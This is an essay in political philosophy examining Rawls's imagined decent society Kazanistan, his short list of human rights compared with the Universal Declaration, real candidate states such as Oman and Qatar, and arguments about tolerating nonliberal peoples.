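Rawls's example of a decent nonliberal society is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim people. Islam is the favoured religion, and only Muslims may hold the upper positions of political authority. Followers of other religions can worship without fear and keep most civic rights. They may serve in the higher ranks of the armed forces, a policy meant to strengthen their loyalty. Kazanistan's theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral struggle, and its rulers have not sought an empire.

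Suppose Miriam, a Christian schoolteacher in Kazanistan, objects to a new rule giving public money only to schools with an Islamic curriculum. She does not have an equal individual vote on who governs the country, so she has to work through the body that represents Christians. When her community chooses its representatives, she can speak against the rule and support candidates who oppose it. Those representatives can then raise the objection in an assembly, where members of the government have to respond.

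The government cannot reply that Christians don't understand education. It has to explain how the rule fits the common good idea of justice, given that one of Kazanistan's special priorities is to be a decent Muslim people that respects its religious minorities. A minister might say that money is short and that Christian schools are free to operate at their own expense. Miriam's community can answer that Christians pay the same taxes as everyone else, and the government then owes them a fuller reply. Miriam has a right to hear the rulers' reasons, but the rulers may still keep the rule.

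She could have become a general, but she cannot become a senior judge, however able she is. She may challenge that exclusion too, and her best argument would be that it conflicts with the country's commitment to respect minorities. Rawls imagines that women in Kazanistan have already won important reforms in this way, after judges agreed that existing norms did not fit the common good idea of justice.

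Jenkins (2005) defends Rawls's argument in *Being Liberal Abroad* and takes such internal criticism to be the normal form of dissent in a decent society. She compares a women's rights group in Kazanistan to the Muslim Women's League, an American organisation that argues for women's equality from Islamic values. The comparison works well for Muslim women, but Miriam has a harder task because she must argue from the principles of a religion she does not follow, before senior judges who all belong to it.

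Now suppose Miriam decides Kazanistan should have no official religion at all. Rawls permits dissent only if it "stays within the basic framework" of the common good idea of justice, and her demand probably falls outside it. He does not say what the government may do if she persists, such as whether it may ban her pamphlets or only stop replying. Her liberty of conscience protects her belief but may not protect her attempts to persuade others. On Jenkins's reading, someone who rejects the common good idea itself can only emigrate.

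Rawls requires a decent nonliberal society to assist emigration, partly because its members may not have equal religious freedom. He insists that religious minorities must have more than a formal right to leave. One objection is that a person who wants to leave may find no country willing to admit her. Rawls replies that many rights depend on someone else's cooperation, such as the right to marry, which does not guarantee anyone a spouse.

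This comparison with marriage is not very convincing, because someone who can't find a country to admit her remains subject to the laws she wanted to escape, while someone who can't find a spouse only remains single. If emigration is supposed to make unequal liberty at home more acceptable, other peoples need to admit at least some of those who leave. Rawls does not require this, although an agreement between peoples would be a natural place to arrange it.

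### Who speaks for people inside a group

Miriam's influence depends on the people who represent Christians, and Rawls says little about them in his guidelines. A council of twelve elderly priests would satisfy the third guideline, since they belong to the group and know its interests. If Miriam disagreed with them about divorce or the education of girls, the government would still hear their opinion as the Christian one. Rawls also doesn't say who assigns people to groups, or whether Miriam can take part both as a Christian and as a woman.

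Nussbaum (2005), in *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality*, raised a similar problem about Rawls's 1971 account of agreements between nations. Many governments do not represent their whole population, and some exclude women or racial minorities from governing. If a country's representative speaks for the state and its existing institutions, he probably does not speak for most of its people. If he speaks for everyone's real interests, the account is too unrealistic to be useful, because an unjust state is unlikely to produce such a representative. She added that women often seek help from international agencies to change their own countries, and that the 1971 account did not allow for this.

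The consultation hierarchy partly addresses this difficulty, since it gives people without high office a way to reach the government. But the same difficulty can arise within each group, because a body that represents the group as it is currently organised may neglect its weaker members.

Rawls saw the danger for women who had suffered long oppression amounting to violations of their human rights. He suggested that a majority of the members of the bodies representing such people might come from among those whose rights had been violated. He evidently felt strongly about this criticism. Idris (2020), in *Islam, Rawls, and the Disciplinary Limits of Late Twentieth-Century Liberal Philosophy*, describes a 1994 letter on which Rawls wrote "NO" beside a summary of the legal scholar Fernando Tesón's complaint that the theory seemed to allow the oppression of women.

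His suggestion would help, especially if women could choose these representatives themselves, but it would not give women equality. The short list of human rights includes formal equality, which requires the law to treat similar cases similarly. But a legislature can decide that sons and daughters are not similar cases and give a daughter half a son's inheritance. A women's council could object and would receive a reasoned reply, perhaps citing scripture, but the society could remain decent even if its rulers kept the law.

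Rawls's "fact of reasonable pluralism" creates another difficulty. Kazanistan allows a good deal of free thought, so over time many of its members, including people born into Muslim families, can be expected to reject the official doctrine. Yet the second criterion requires them to recognise their legal duties as fitting with the society's idea of justice.

Rawls can say that non-Muslims need to agree only about the country's priorities, not about theology. He conjectures that they would be less attached to some of these priorities but would still consider them significant. This is plausible for the priority of respecting minorities, but less so for the priority of remaining a Muslim people, particularly among those whom it keeps out of office.

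### Where decency begins and ends

Miriam's position would be different under other kinds of regime. The table describes a typical case of each.

| | Slave society, if she is a slave | Benevolent absolutism | Kazanistan | Liberal democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her human rights | Denied | Honoured | Secured by law | Secured as part of a longer list of equal rights |
| Her part in politics | None | None that is meaningful | Through her group | An equal vote |
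| If she objects to a law | She risks punishment | The ruler may listen if he wishes | Her group is entitled to a reasoned reply | She can publish, organise and help vote the government out |
| The highest offices | Closed | Open only if the ruler chooses | Closed to non-Muslims | Open to all citizens |

Kazanistan is easy to tell apart from a slave society or a liberal democracy. It is harder to tell apart from a benevolent absolutism, where the people also have no regular means of removing their rulers. If a king reads every petition and grants half of them, his subjects may get what they want more often than Miriam does. Rawls would still not count the society as well-ordered, because its members depend on the king's habits and have no recognised part in making decisions. This is a reasonable ground for the distinction, because being entitled to an answer gives a person a standing that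 merely receiving favours does not.

But the entitlement could become empty. The rulers of a decent people may reject every objection as long as they explain themselves, and Rawls says only that consultation "may influence the outcome". If no objection changed any decision in thirty years, it would be hard to call the members' role substantial. Rawls gives no test for deciding when a consultation hierarchy has become an absolutist regime that still holds consultations.

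Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, points out that Rawls's case for respecting decent societies relies heavily on their openness to dissent, although his list of human rights omits freedom of expression and peaceful assembly. A government could censor its critics, have the secret police watch them and prosecute a few for supposed tax evasion, all without obviously violating any right on the list. The few prosecutions might frighten everyone else into silence. Consultation would continue, but only mild opinions would reach the assemblies.

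Shang calls such a regime a "delinquent state" and places it, with benevolent absolutisms, in a category between decent societies and outlaw states. It already fails Rawls's second criterion, because its officials do not answer dissent in good faith, but outsiders could easily mistake it for a decent society. Shang therefore proposes making the protection of dissent an explicit requirement, which seems a clear improvement. A society could meet this requirement without becoming liberal, since people could be free to criticise a religious qualification for office while the qualification remained in force.

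### Rights without elections

Critics of the category often say that only democracies reliably protect human rights, even the few on Rawls's list. Rawls concedes that this "may be true". He explains that his remarks about decent hierarchical societies are conceptual. He is asking whether we can imagine such a society and whether we should tolerate it if it existed. He even says that if history and social theory showed that hierarchical regimes are always or nearly always oppressive, the case for liberal democracy would be made.

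That is a large concession for someone describing a *realistic* utopia. Rawls wanted his theory to guide foreign policy, and although an imaginary case can refute the claim that every conceivable nonliberal society is unacceptable, it cannot establish how a foreign ministry should treat existing governments. Elsewhere, however, he maintains that a society like Kazanistan might well exist.

A decent society like Kazanistan might not last, because its rulers, unlike democratic politicians, do not risk losing office when they violate rights. They risk only having to give an unconvincing explanation. Rawls says that a decent government is viable provided that its rulers do not become corrupt, either by favouring the rich or by enjoying power for its own sake. Constitutional democracies have elections largely because nobody can count on this. Independent courts might help restrain rulers in a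 decent society, but their senior judges would come from the same religious group as the rulers.

In her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, Förster (2012) compared actual nondemocracies from 2000 to 2009. She used country profiles from the Economist Intelligence Unit, human rights reports from the US State Department, and reports from Freedom House. Because no real country fully meets Rawls's criteria, she looked for "aspiring" decent regimes, which generally honour the listed rights but may occasionally violate them.

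She first removed countries that were not autonomous and those that the Economist Intelligence Unit classed as full or flawed democracies. She then excluded regimes that failed to grant one or more of four groups of rights (life, liberty, property and formal equality), and finally those with less than five years of stability. After examining political participation and human rights more closely in the nine that remained, she concluded that Qatar, Singapore and, with deficits, Oman qualified, though only on a weak interpretation of formal equality.

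These results support the critics more than they support Rawls. Very few of the world's nondemocracies passed even a relaxed version of his test. But this comparison cannot establish that the lack of democracy caused the violations elsewhere, since many of the excluded countries may also have been poor or at war. The three that passed have small populations, and Förster herself thinks that consultation suits small countries better. A decade of fairly good conduct also does not show that rights were *secure*, because it does not show what would have happened under a worse ruler.

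### Real candidates for decency

According to Förster, the political scientist Michael Doyle had suggested Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and possibly Bhutan as candidates for decent societies in 2006, and thought Oman fitted best. The international relations theorist Chris Brown had named Singapore as a "mildly authoritarian" example. Bahrain and Kuwait failed Förster's screening because of repeated reports that police had abused detainees, usually with no known punishment for the officers.

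In Oman, the sultan ruled as an absolute monarch but had an elected Consultative Council, which reviewed economic and social legislation and could question some ministers. It had no authority over defence or foreign affairs. People could also take complaints to their local governor or to the sultan himself, who toured the country each year to hear them. Doyle and Förster count this in Oman's favour. Yet a benevolent absolute monarch might equally well hear complaints on tour. Förster's test makes it hard to tell a decent society from a benevolent absolutism, because a regime can meet her participation requirement through any one of elections, political associations, representative institutions or access to the ruler.

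She also dropped the condition that officials sincerely believe in the justice of the law, because she found no satisfactory way to measure it. Doyle had not measured it much better. His table of eight countries had only three entries for this condition, and they concerned matters such as fair trials and the torture of prisoners. In Qatar, judges held their posts at the government's discretion, and around half of them were foreigners who needed residence permits. An observer could therefore infer almost nothing about their beliefs from their public support for the legal system.

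Qatar raises a more serious problem. By Förster's figures, only 225,000 of its roughly 1.8 million inhabitants were citizens, and about 50,000 citizens could vote in the 2007 municipal elections. Foreigners made up three-quarters of the workforce and needed their employer's consent to leave the country. Rawls requires a decent society to secure human rights for all "members of the people" and to place every member in a group that it consults. Qatar was nowhere near decent if foreign workers count as members, but if they do not, a government can meet his requirements while consulting only a small minority of the population. The exit rule is especially damaging because Rawls relies heavily on the freedom to leave.

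Singapore does not much resemble Kazanistan. Its citizens voted as individuals in parliamentary elections, which the same party had won continuously since 1959. The government restricted speech and public protest, and critics faced lawsuits. Singapore could still be decent in some other way, since Rawls leaves room for decent peoples without a consultation hierarchy, but the lawsuits are hard to reconcile with a right to dissent and receive a respectful reply. Shang's category of delinquent states seems to fit at least as well.

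Brunei was probably the closest match in institutional form. Villagers elected consultative councils by secret vote, these councils met regularly with the minister of home affairs, and the sultan took advice from several national councils but made the decisions himself. Förster nevertheless excluded Brunei because of its record on property rights and formal equality. Bhutan failed the stability requirement because it was turning from a monarchy into a democracy, a change it completed in 2008 with its first free and fair elections. Förster mentions it as a society that may have moved from decency to liberal democracy, the path Rawls hoped decent peoples would take.

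All these descriptions use data that end in 2009, so they show which countries people have seriously proposed as decent, not how those countries should be classified today. None of the proposed states clearly met every part of the second criterion.

### Whether the category fits the conclusion too neatly

Rawls may have begun with the conclusion that liberals should tolerate some nonliberal societies and then invented one, Kazanistan, they could hardly refuse to tolerate. Kazanistan respects its minorities, promotes their members to military command, answers its critics and improves the position of women. The only disadvantage Rawls specifies for non-Muslims is exclusion from high office.

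The manuscript's history lends some support to the suspicion. Idris found in Rawls's papers that Rawls invented Kazanistan in March 1998, during the final revisions, although he had included acceptable hierarchical societies in the theory since the 1993 lecture. Rawls's reading on Islamic consultation included newspaper articles from Germany and a paper by the historian Roy Mottahedeh on the ninth to eleventh centuries. Idris argues that the supposedly abstract example came from a limited set of texts, conversations and political debates about Islam. In another article, *The Kazanistan Papers* (2020), he describes a mismatch between what Rawls wrote about Islam and the world politics recorded in Rawls's archive.

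Kazanistan illustrates a category that Rawls already had and did not arrive at by studying Muslim societies, though this origin does not show that the category is wrong. El Amine (2020), in *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West*, objects more directly that Rawls built Kazanistan out of Islamic values and that it is not an idealised version of any actual Islamic people. Liberal democracy, by contrast, has a long institutional history that a philosopher can idealise.

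Rawls would reply that strict standards exclude every country, since no existing country is a fully just constitutional democracy either. He also claims precedents for Kazanistan in the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians and in the spiritual interpretation of jihad that was once common in Islamic countries. But these are precedents for separate features of Kazanistan. The Ottomans ruled an empire, which Kazanistan's rulers have not sought, and neither example shows that a government has ever given its religious minorities a right to a reasoned reply.

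Inventing a favourable example is a fair way to show whether *any* nonliberal society could be acceptable, because one possible case is enough. The example becomes misleading when people judge just as favourably real governments that share its religious or hierarchical character but lack its safeguards.

Rawls claimed more than the example supports when he wrote that something like Kazanistan is "the best we can realistically—and coherently—hope for". Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, calls this a counsel of despair and argues that we need not accept it. The remark is strange, because Rawls believed liberal democracy was superior and hoped that decent peoples would move towards it. Perhaps he meant only that it is the best we can hope for where most people want a religious state. But even in Kazanistan, the judges once decided that the old rules about women were inconsistent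 with the country's idea of justice, and they could decide the same about the rule that keeps Miriam from becoming a judge.

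## The short list of human rights

The rule that keeps Miriam from becoming a judge is unjust by liberal standards, but it does not violate her human rights as Rawls understands them. He reserves the term for a special class of urgent rights that every society must honour, whatever its traditions. Citizens of a liberal democracy have all of these rights and many others. Rawls's list is much shorter than the United Nations' list. The philosopher Matthias Katzer (2022) writes in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples* that it disappointed many advocates of human rights.

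### What is on the list

Rawls names rights to life, liberty, property and formal equality. He introduces them with "Among the human rights are", so he may not have meant the list to be complete. How he qualifies each right matters more than its name.

| Right | What it secures | What a society may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Physical security and the means of subsistence | Allow large inequalities above subsistence |
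| Freedom from servitude | No slavery, serfdom or forced occupation | Reserve some positions for some groups |
| Liberty of conscience | Enough to ensure freedom of religion and thought | Give one religion privileges, including the highest offices |
| Property | Personal property | Keep land or factories in public ownership |
| Formal equality | The law treats similar cases similarly | Put men and women in different legal categories |

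Rawls's right to life includes a right to subsistence. He agrees with the philosopher Henry Shue that subsistence includes minimum economic security, because people cannot make sensible use of any liberty without some material means. Even a government that never arrests anyone therefore violates human rights if it exports grain while one of its provinces starves.

The list omits democratic participation and equal citizenship, as well as free expression and peaceful assembly, whose absence Shang pointed out. A government that bans demonstrations and fines the organisers violates no right on the list, though one that shoots peaceful demonstrators violates the right to life. Even the right to be consulted, which a decent people must grant, does not seem to be a human right, since Rawls's benevolent absolutisms honour human rights without granting it. If a king abolished Kazanistan's assemblies,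 the country would lose its place in the Society of Peoples, but on this account his subjects would keep all their human rights.

### What the rights are for

Many defenders of human rights start from a view of what human beings are, for example that they have equal worth in the eyes of God. Rawls does not deny such views, but he avoids relying on them because many decent peoples might reject them as Western or liberal. He describes human rights by what they do in the relations between peoples, and gives them three roles:

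1. A society must honour them for its political institutions and legal order to be decent.
2. If a society honours them, other peoples have no justification for forceful intervention, which for Rawls includes diplomatic and economic sanctions as well as military force.
3. They set a limit to how much peoples may differ from one another.

A society must honour human rights to be decent, but honouring them is enough for it to be left in peace. A benevolent absolutism honours them, so nobody may invade it even though it is not decent.

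As Katzer points out, Rawls's second role for human rights rules out intervention only where a society respects them. Some readers also take it to mean that any society that violates the rights is open to intervention. Tasioulas, for example, takes Rawls to mean that sufficiently extensive and persistent violations justify force in principle. Katzer thinks the list is too long for this reading, since it would be strange to send an army to secure a sect's freedom to worship. Rawls does write that an outlaw state may face forceful sanctions and even intervention "in grave cases", which suggests that force is a response to the worst violations and that milder ones call for something less.

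Human rights also restrict how well-ordered peoples fight. The soldiers and civilians of an outlaw state keep their rights during a war, and Rawls wants their enemies to respect those rights as far as possible. One of his reasons is that people learn what human rights mean from how others treat them. He condemned the fire-bombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which were attacks mainly on civilians, as very grave wrongs.

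### The list and the Universal Declaration

The United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) has thirty articles. In a footnote, Rawls says that Articles 3 to 18 may count as "human rights proper", "pending certain questions of interpretation". He adds a second class of rights that follow obviously from the first, covering the extreme cases in the conventions on genocide (1948) and apartheid (1973). He sets aside some of the remaining articles because they state liberal aspirations and others because they presuppose specific kinds of institutions.

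This footnote accepts many more rights than the short list mentions. Articles 3 to 18 include a fair and public hearing, the presumption of innocence, privacy, freedom of movement and a nationality. Most of these pose no difficulty for Kazanistan, because a country can hold fair trials without holding elections. Article 14 also fills part of the gap in Rawls's discussion of emigration by giving people a right to seek and enjoy asylum abroad, but it covers only those fleeing persecution, and Miriam is not persecuted. The difficulties for Kazanistan come from Articles 7, 16 and 18.

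Article 7 entitles everyone "without any discrimination to equal protection of the law". On a narrow reading, courts must apply the law impartially, which is roughly what Rawls means by formal equality. Kazanistan's courts can meet this standard by punishing a Muslim who steals from Miriam as they would any other thief, and by applying the religious bar on judges to every Christian applicant. On a wider reading, the laws themselves may not discriminate, so the religious qualification for office plainly violates the article. The wording favours the wider reading, because the article also protects people against discrimination "in violation of this Declaration", and the Declaration elsewhere rules out distinctions of religion and promises equal access to public service. Rawls could reply that those promises are in Articles 2 and 21, outside the range he accepts, but Kazanistan would then comply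 with Article 7 only because the article required very little.

Article 16 gives men and women equal rights "as to marriage, during marriage and at its dissolution", and allows no limitation due to religion. Rawls says nothing about Kazanistan's family law, except that dissent has led to important reforms in the rights and role of women. Suppose the reforms left in place a traditional rule that a Muslim woman may not marry a Christian man, and Miriam's brother wants to marry a Muslim colleague. The couple would have no complaint under the short list, because it contains no right to marry and the rule treats all Muslim women alike. The rule violates Article 16, and it is hard to see how any reading of the article could change that.

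Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's religion and to practise and teach it in public. It does not forbid an official religion, so Kazanistan mostly complies. Rawls says its rulers hold that only God may punish wrong belief, which suggests that they would not prosecute a Muslim who became a Christian. But a Muslim judge who converted would presumably lose his post, which is a heavy penalty for using a freedom. Article 18 also seems stricter than the short list on states that confine a minority's worship to a few licensed buildings.

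So the list and the footnote conflict as written. Rawls has to read Article 7 narrowly for Kazanistan to count as decent. He could accept Article 16 as written, since a Muslim people could adopt equal marriage laws and still reserve its high offices for Muslims. This would answer much of the criticism about women, but he would have to admit that human rights sometimes require more than formal equality.

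Rawls's treatment of apartheid raises a similar problem. Apartheid excluded people from political power because of their race, and Rawls counts it as a violation of human rights. He could say that apartheid also did much worse things to its victims, while Christians in Kazanistan keep most of their civic rights. But a country that treated a racial minority exactly as Kazanistan treats its Christians would seem to satisfy the short list, and few liberals would readily accept it. Either they are too tolerant of religious exclusion, or race differs from religion in some way that Rawls does not explain.

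The reasons for stopping at Article 18 are weak too. Rawls cites social security (Article 22) and equal pay for equal work (Article 23) as rights that presuppose specific institutions. But the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalism About Human Rights* (2004), notes that the right to a fair hearing, which Rawls accepts, also presupposes institutions. Rawls might reply that every decent society needs courts but not a pension scheme. By his own account, though, every decent society also needs a way for its members to object to what the government does, so this reply would put some right to speak on the list. His footnote does not discuss Articles 19 to 21, which cover expression, assembly and voting, the rights his critics most miss.

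### Where the list comes from

Rawls makes several remarks that could each support the list, rather than setting out one argument for it. The arguments readers have built from these remarks lead to different lists.

In one remark, Rawls says that human rights are necessary conditions of any system of social cooperation, and that where a government regularly violates them, there is only command by force. Freeman defends this as the basis of the account of human rights, which fits his view that people depend far more on cooperation within their own society than on cooperation between societies.

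This argument works well for security, subsistence, freedom from slavery and some personal property. It works less well for liberty of conscience, since many societies have persecuted a small sect while everyone else went on farming, trading and raising families. Rawls would have to say that the persecuted are not cooperating with the rest, even if the rest are cooperating with one another. That is reasonable, but it changes the test to whether *each* member takes part on acceptable terms, and Miriam could ask why terms that exclude her from the bench are acceptable.

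Katzer objects instead that the argument gives a reason to include these rights on the list but no reason to leave others off. Cooperation may be impossible without freedom from slavery, but freedom of speech does not prevent it.

A second approach looks for the rights that liberal and decent societies have in common. Liberal societies secure these rights for free and equal citizens, while decent societies, which think of people first as members of groups, secure them so that people can carry out their duties. Cohen shows how this might work in a Confucian setting. A woman with a duty to look after her parents cannot do so from prison, so she can demand protection from arbitrary arrest on the basis of that duty, without claiming that she autonomously chooses her own ends.

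Rawls cannot derive his list of human rights from the rights that liberal and decent peoples both secure, because he uses the list to decide which societies are decent. That overlap would also give him more rights than he wants. In Kazanistan, his imagined decent society, members may express political dissent, receive a reasoned reply and emigrate with assistance. Liberal citizens may do the same in their own way, so a list based on the overlap would include a right to dissent.

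Rawls also says that his list is not "politically parochial", meaning that nobody can reject it as peculiarly liberal or Western. This would be a reason to prefer it if longer lists were parochial. But in *What human rights mean*, Beitz observes that the experts who composed the Universal Declaration represented a wide range of ethical traditions and made an unusual effort to understand one another. Their diversity does not prove that the Declaration is right, but it makes the document harder to dismiss as a Western project. Katzer adds that a standard is parochial only if its supporters apply it to others without examining the reasons for and against it. On that view, we have to examine those reasons before calling the longer list parochial.

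If human rights are meant to mark where sovereignty ends and intervention may begin, there is good reason to keep the list short, because intervention does so much harm. But this argument supports a shorter list than Rawls's. The Responsibility to Protect, a doctrine whose legal status is still disputed, allows military intervention as a last resort against genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. It does not list personal property or a sufficient measure of liberty of conscience, which are both on Rawls's list. Rawls counts sanctions as a form of intervention, which could justify including these rights, but the stakes are then lower and there is less need for a short list.

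Katzer thinks the best explanation is the self-determination of peoples. Rawls writes that it is good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life, and that this is a reason to leave peoples considerable room to govern themselves. A liberal people also wants justice for everyone, including people abroad, so it has to weigh that aim against self-determination. On Katzer's reconstruction, Rawls thinks self-determination can outweigh the wish to spread liberal institutions, but only where a society's institutions serve the good of its members. A society of masters and slaves does not qualify, because the slaves get nothing from its self-government.

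The argument from self-determination explains why the list is not longer, which the appeal to social cooperation does not. The rights needed for cooperation set the minimum, and respect for self-determination keeps outsiders from demanding more. Liberals could also accept this argument without first accepting the rest of Rawls's theory.

Katzer doubts that it succeeds. A longer list would seriously threaten self-determination only if outsiders enforced it, and they mostly don't. A government that bans opposition newspapers may face critical reports and perhaps lose some aid, but it can keep the ban. Liberal peoples might also have a selfish reason to want more rights on the list, since an illiberal party could win an election at home and outside pressure would then be useful. Katzer concludes that Rawls's balance is not unreasonable, but that Rawls has not shown it would be unreasonable to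 ask for more.

A people can determine its own future only if its members have some way to form and express opinions about it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a censored population is attached to its institutions or only seems to be. So respect for self-determination is a reason to add free expression to the list, even if it is also a reason to leave out a right to liberal democracy.

### Whether human rights do more than limit sovereignty

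Beitz's main objection is that governments, courts and activists use human rights for many purposes that Rawls leaves out. In 2000, Beitz already suspected that Rawls disagreed with cosmopolitans more than Rawls admitted, including over the content of human rights. A year later, in *Human rights as a common concern*, Beitz described the doctrine of human rights as a "moral touchstone". People use it to criticise their own institutions, choose reforms to aim for and, increasingly, judge international economic bodies. A women's organisation that cites Article 16 in a campaign to change the divorce law is using human rights in the ordinary way, without calling for military intervention.

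Charles Beitz's *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009) keeps Rawls's method of identifying human rights by their role in international life, but gives them a wider role. Governments have the first responsibility for protecting their own people. When they fail, outsiders may have reason to impose sanctions, give aid or advice, or support local reformers. The violation of a right can be a strong reason to send election observers even if it would be a poor reason for war.

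The philosopher James Nickel makes a similar point in his 2006 essay *Are Human Rights Mainly Implemented by Intervention?*, arguing that they are not. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, can rule against a state, but it has limited powers if the state refuses to comply. If human rights law usually works through rulings, reports and embarrassment, the danger of intervention is a weak reason to keep the list short.

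One could reply that Rawls was describing how things should be, so how diplomats and lawyers use the term "human rights" does not refute him. The philosopher David Reidy offers a more conciliatory defence, which Katzer discusses. Reidy thinks that Rawls's list contains only the rights that bind states whether or not they consent, while most international human rights law binds states because they have signed treaties. If so, we can accept both Rawls's short list and the longer lists in the treaties.

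Katzer answers that governments come under pressure to sign the treaties and comply with them, for instance when donors consider a country's human rights record in distributing aid. He also argues that Rawls's theory has no place for such pressure, since Rawls treats international norms as things that peoples enforce and leaves everything else to private citizens. This slightly overstates the case, because Rawls says explicitly that liberal peoples have a right to raise critical objections to decent societies, and that doing so is consistent with those societies' liberties. But raising objections is not the same as showing that a decent people has failed to meet a shared standard, and Beitz thinks human rights provide such a standard.

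Some of this disagreement is about the term "human rights". Rawls could call the rights on his list "urgent rights" and let Beitz use "human rights" for the longer list, without changing his account of war and intervention. The remaining dispute is about what a liberal government may officially say to Kazanistan. If Miriam's exclusion from office violates an international standard, the government can say that Kazanistan owes her a change in the law, whereas on Rawls's view it can say only that liberals think the law unjust.

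### Whether the list bends to fit decent peoples

Critics also suspect that Rawls limited the rights on the list so that Kazanistan could satisfy them. The list requires sufficient but not equal liberty of conscience, which allows Kazanistan's official religion, and only formal equality, which allows its religious test for office. If Rawls chose the rights to fit societies he had already decided to accept, the fact that those societies honour them is not a reason to accept them.

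Cohen gives the best answer to this suspicion, because he defends a shorter list of rights than liberal justice requires without mentioning what decent peoples happen to accept. He distinguishes two ideas that are both called minimalism. Justificatory minimalism is the view that people should be able to present human rights without relying on any one religion or philosophy, so that believers of many kinds can find their own reasons to support them. Substantive minimalism is the view that the rights should be few and should mainly protect people from physical violence. The writer Michael Ignatieff had moved from the first idea to the second, arguing that only a very thin list could win universal assent.

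Cohen thinks this is a mistake. It would follow if human rights had to come from what the world's moral traditions already agree on. But traditions change, and their members disagree about how to interpret them. The Catholic Church long taught that error has no rights, but at the Second Vatican Council it defended religious freedom by appealing to the dignity of the person, an idea it had always held. Cohen suggests that Muslims could similarly distinguish God's law from fallible human readings of it and leave final judgment of belief to God. A list of human rights can therefore include rights that a tradition's current leaders don't accept.

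Cohen thinks the list should be shorter than a list of liberal rights, for three reasons. First, if a society makes decisions through a process that represents its members' interests and opinions, outsiders should hesitate to impose a standard those members reject. Second, people can have an obligation to obey laws that are not fully just, and where they do, foreigners should be slower to demand changes. Third, liberals believe that reasonable people disagree about difficult moral questions, which is a reason to ask less of other societies than of their own. Cohen's example is an Islamic democracy that restricts who may hold office or form a political party. He considers such a country unjust but does not think it violates human rights.

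This is very close to Rawls's position, and Cohen says that Rawls is not a substantive minimalist, since his list goes beyond bodily security. But Cohen's account leads to a different list. For Cohen, human rights secure membership in a political society, which means that its institutions give due consideration to a person's interests, both in how they make decisions and in what they decide. That requires some process for representing people's interests, and it helps to explain why the Universal Declaration includes education, assembly and expression. Rawls requires a decent people to have such a process but does not call representation a human right. On Cohen's view it would be one, and a benevolent absolutism, which consults nobody, would violate human rights for that reason alone.

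Rawls does not include democracy on his list of human rights. In *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* (2006), Cohen answers no, although he believes justice requires democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* (2003), however, gives the right to engage in political activity as an ordinary example of a human right. Annabelle Lever (2017) remains uncomfortable with Cohen's conclusion, though mainly because of gaps in our understanding of rights in general.

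The charge that Rawls bent the list to fit Kazanistan is partly right. There are respectable reasons, independent of Kazanistan, for leaving out equal political rights, but none of them explains why he also left out free expression. He could have included it without losing his example, since Kazanistan could easily grant it.

Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, offers another argument for short lists. A theory of human rights should give determinate answers, he argues, and a minimal theory is more likely to do so. This may be true of the ban on slavery, but it does little to support Rawls on religion. A rule that everyone may worship in public requires more of a government than Rawls's "sufficient measure of liberty of conscience" does, but a judge would find it much easier to apply.

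### A harmless society that practises human sacrifice

In the main text, Rawls justifies refusing to tolerate outlaw states largely on the grounds that they are aggressive and dangerous, and that all peoples are safer if such states change or are forced to change. This reasoning does not cover a state that abuses its own population but leaves its neighbours alone, a case Rawls addresses in a footnote.

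Rawls imagines a developed society resembling the Aztecs, whose practices cannot be put down to unfavourable conditions. It is harmless to every law-abiding member of the Society of Peoples, but it holds its own lower class as slaves and keeps the younger ones for human sacrifice in its temples. Rawls says there is a prima facie case for some kind of intervention even though the society threatens no other people.

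Rawls would first try to persuade a society that violates human rights to stop. He asks whether a "tactful approach" could work, and suggests making its rulers realise that they cannot take part in international cooperation, which would benefit them, unless they honour human rights. If they want trade, other peoples can refuse it, and then impose sanctions. If the offences are egregious and sanctions fail, Rawls thinks forceful intervention would be acceptable and indeed "called for". He makes an exception for isolated societies that have no contact with liberal or decent ones, but only because outsiders have no real way to influence them.

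The case shows that the list binds even societies that never agreed to it and threaten nobody. It also shows why the second role of human rights matters so much to Kazanistan. Both countries are peaceful, and each has an official religion that shapes its laws, but only Kazanistan honours the list.

Rawls's conclusion is surely right, but his explanation is odd. He says that a system driven by slavery and the threat of sacrifice is not a system of cooperation and cannot be part of an international one. Yet this society might keep its treaties and pay for its imports, as many slave-owning states have done. Even if its trading partners did have a complaint, the main reason to stop the killing would be what happens to the people in the temples. Rawls is reluctant to say so because he wants to avoid resting human rights on a theory of the person. Cohen's idea of membership supports the point without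 such a theory, because the slaves live under the society's laws but its institutions give their interests no weight.

The footnote is less helpful about violations that are not egregious. Suppose a peaceful government closes all the churches of a small sect and fines anyone who worships at home, but otherwise treats its members like everyone else. It has violated liberty of conscience on any reading of the list, so Rawls's definition makes it an outlaw state, like the society with the temples. Yet its policy would not justify a military attack. Rawls's remarks elsewhere suggest that well-ordered peoples would expose the policy in a public forum, and might then deny the government economic assistance or exclude it from mutually beneficial arrangements. He regards the choice among these measures as a matter of political judgment about their likely consequences, and he thinks philosophy has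 little to add to it.

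## The argument for tolerating decent peoples

Kazanistan honours every right on Rawls's short list of human rights, so other peoples have no violation to expose or punish. A liberal government that considers Kazanistan's religious test for office unjust must still decide how to treat the country. "Toleration" could mean several policies, and Rawls's argument supports some better than others.

### Four attitudes to an unjust law abroad

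| Attitude | Why the liberal government does not coerce Kazanistan | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent forbearance | Pressure would fail or cost too much | Apply pressure once the costs fall |
| Non-intervention with open criticism | Coercing a peaceful society would be wrong | Condemn the religious test, reward reform and withhold full membership |
| Equal standing | Kazanistan has a claim to respect as an equal | Raise objections, but not use sanctions or subsidies to change its laws |
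| Approval | The government sees nothing wrong with the test | Nothing, since it has no complaint |

Rawls defends a form of toleration that requires liberal peoples to refrain from military, economic and diplomatic sanctions against a tolerated society and to recognise it as an equal member in good standing of the Society of Peoples. Members also have obligations, including a duty of civility, which requires them to give other peoples reasons that all of them can share. Kazanistan could defend a claim to fishing waters by citing a treaty or its need for food, but not by citing a revelation that its neighbours do not accept.

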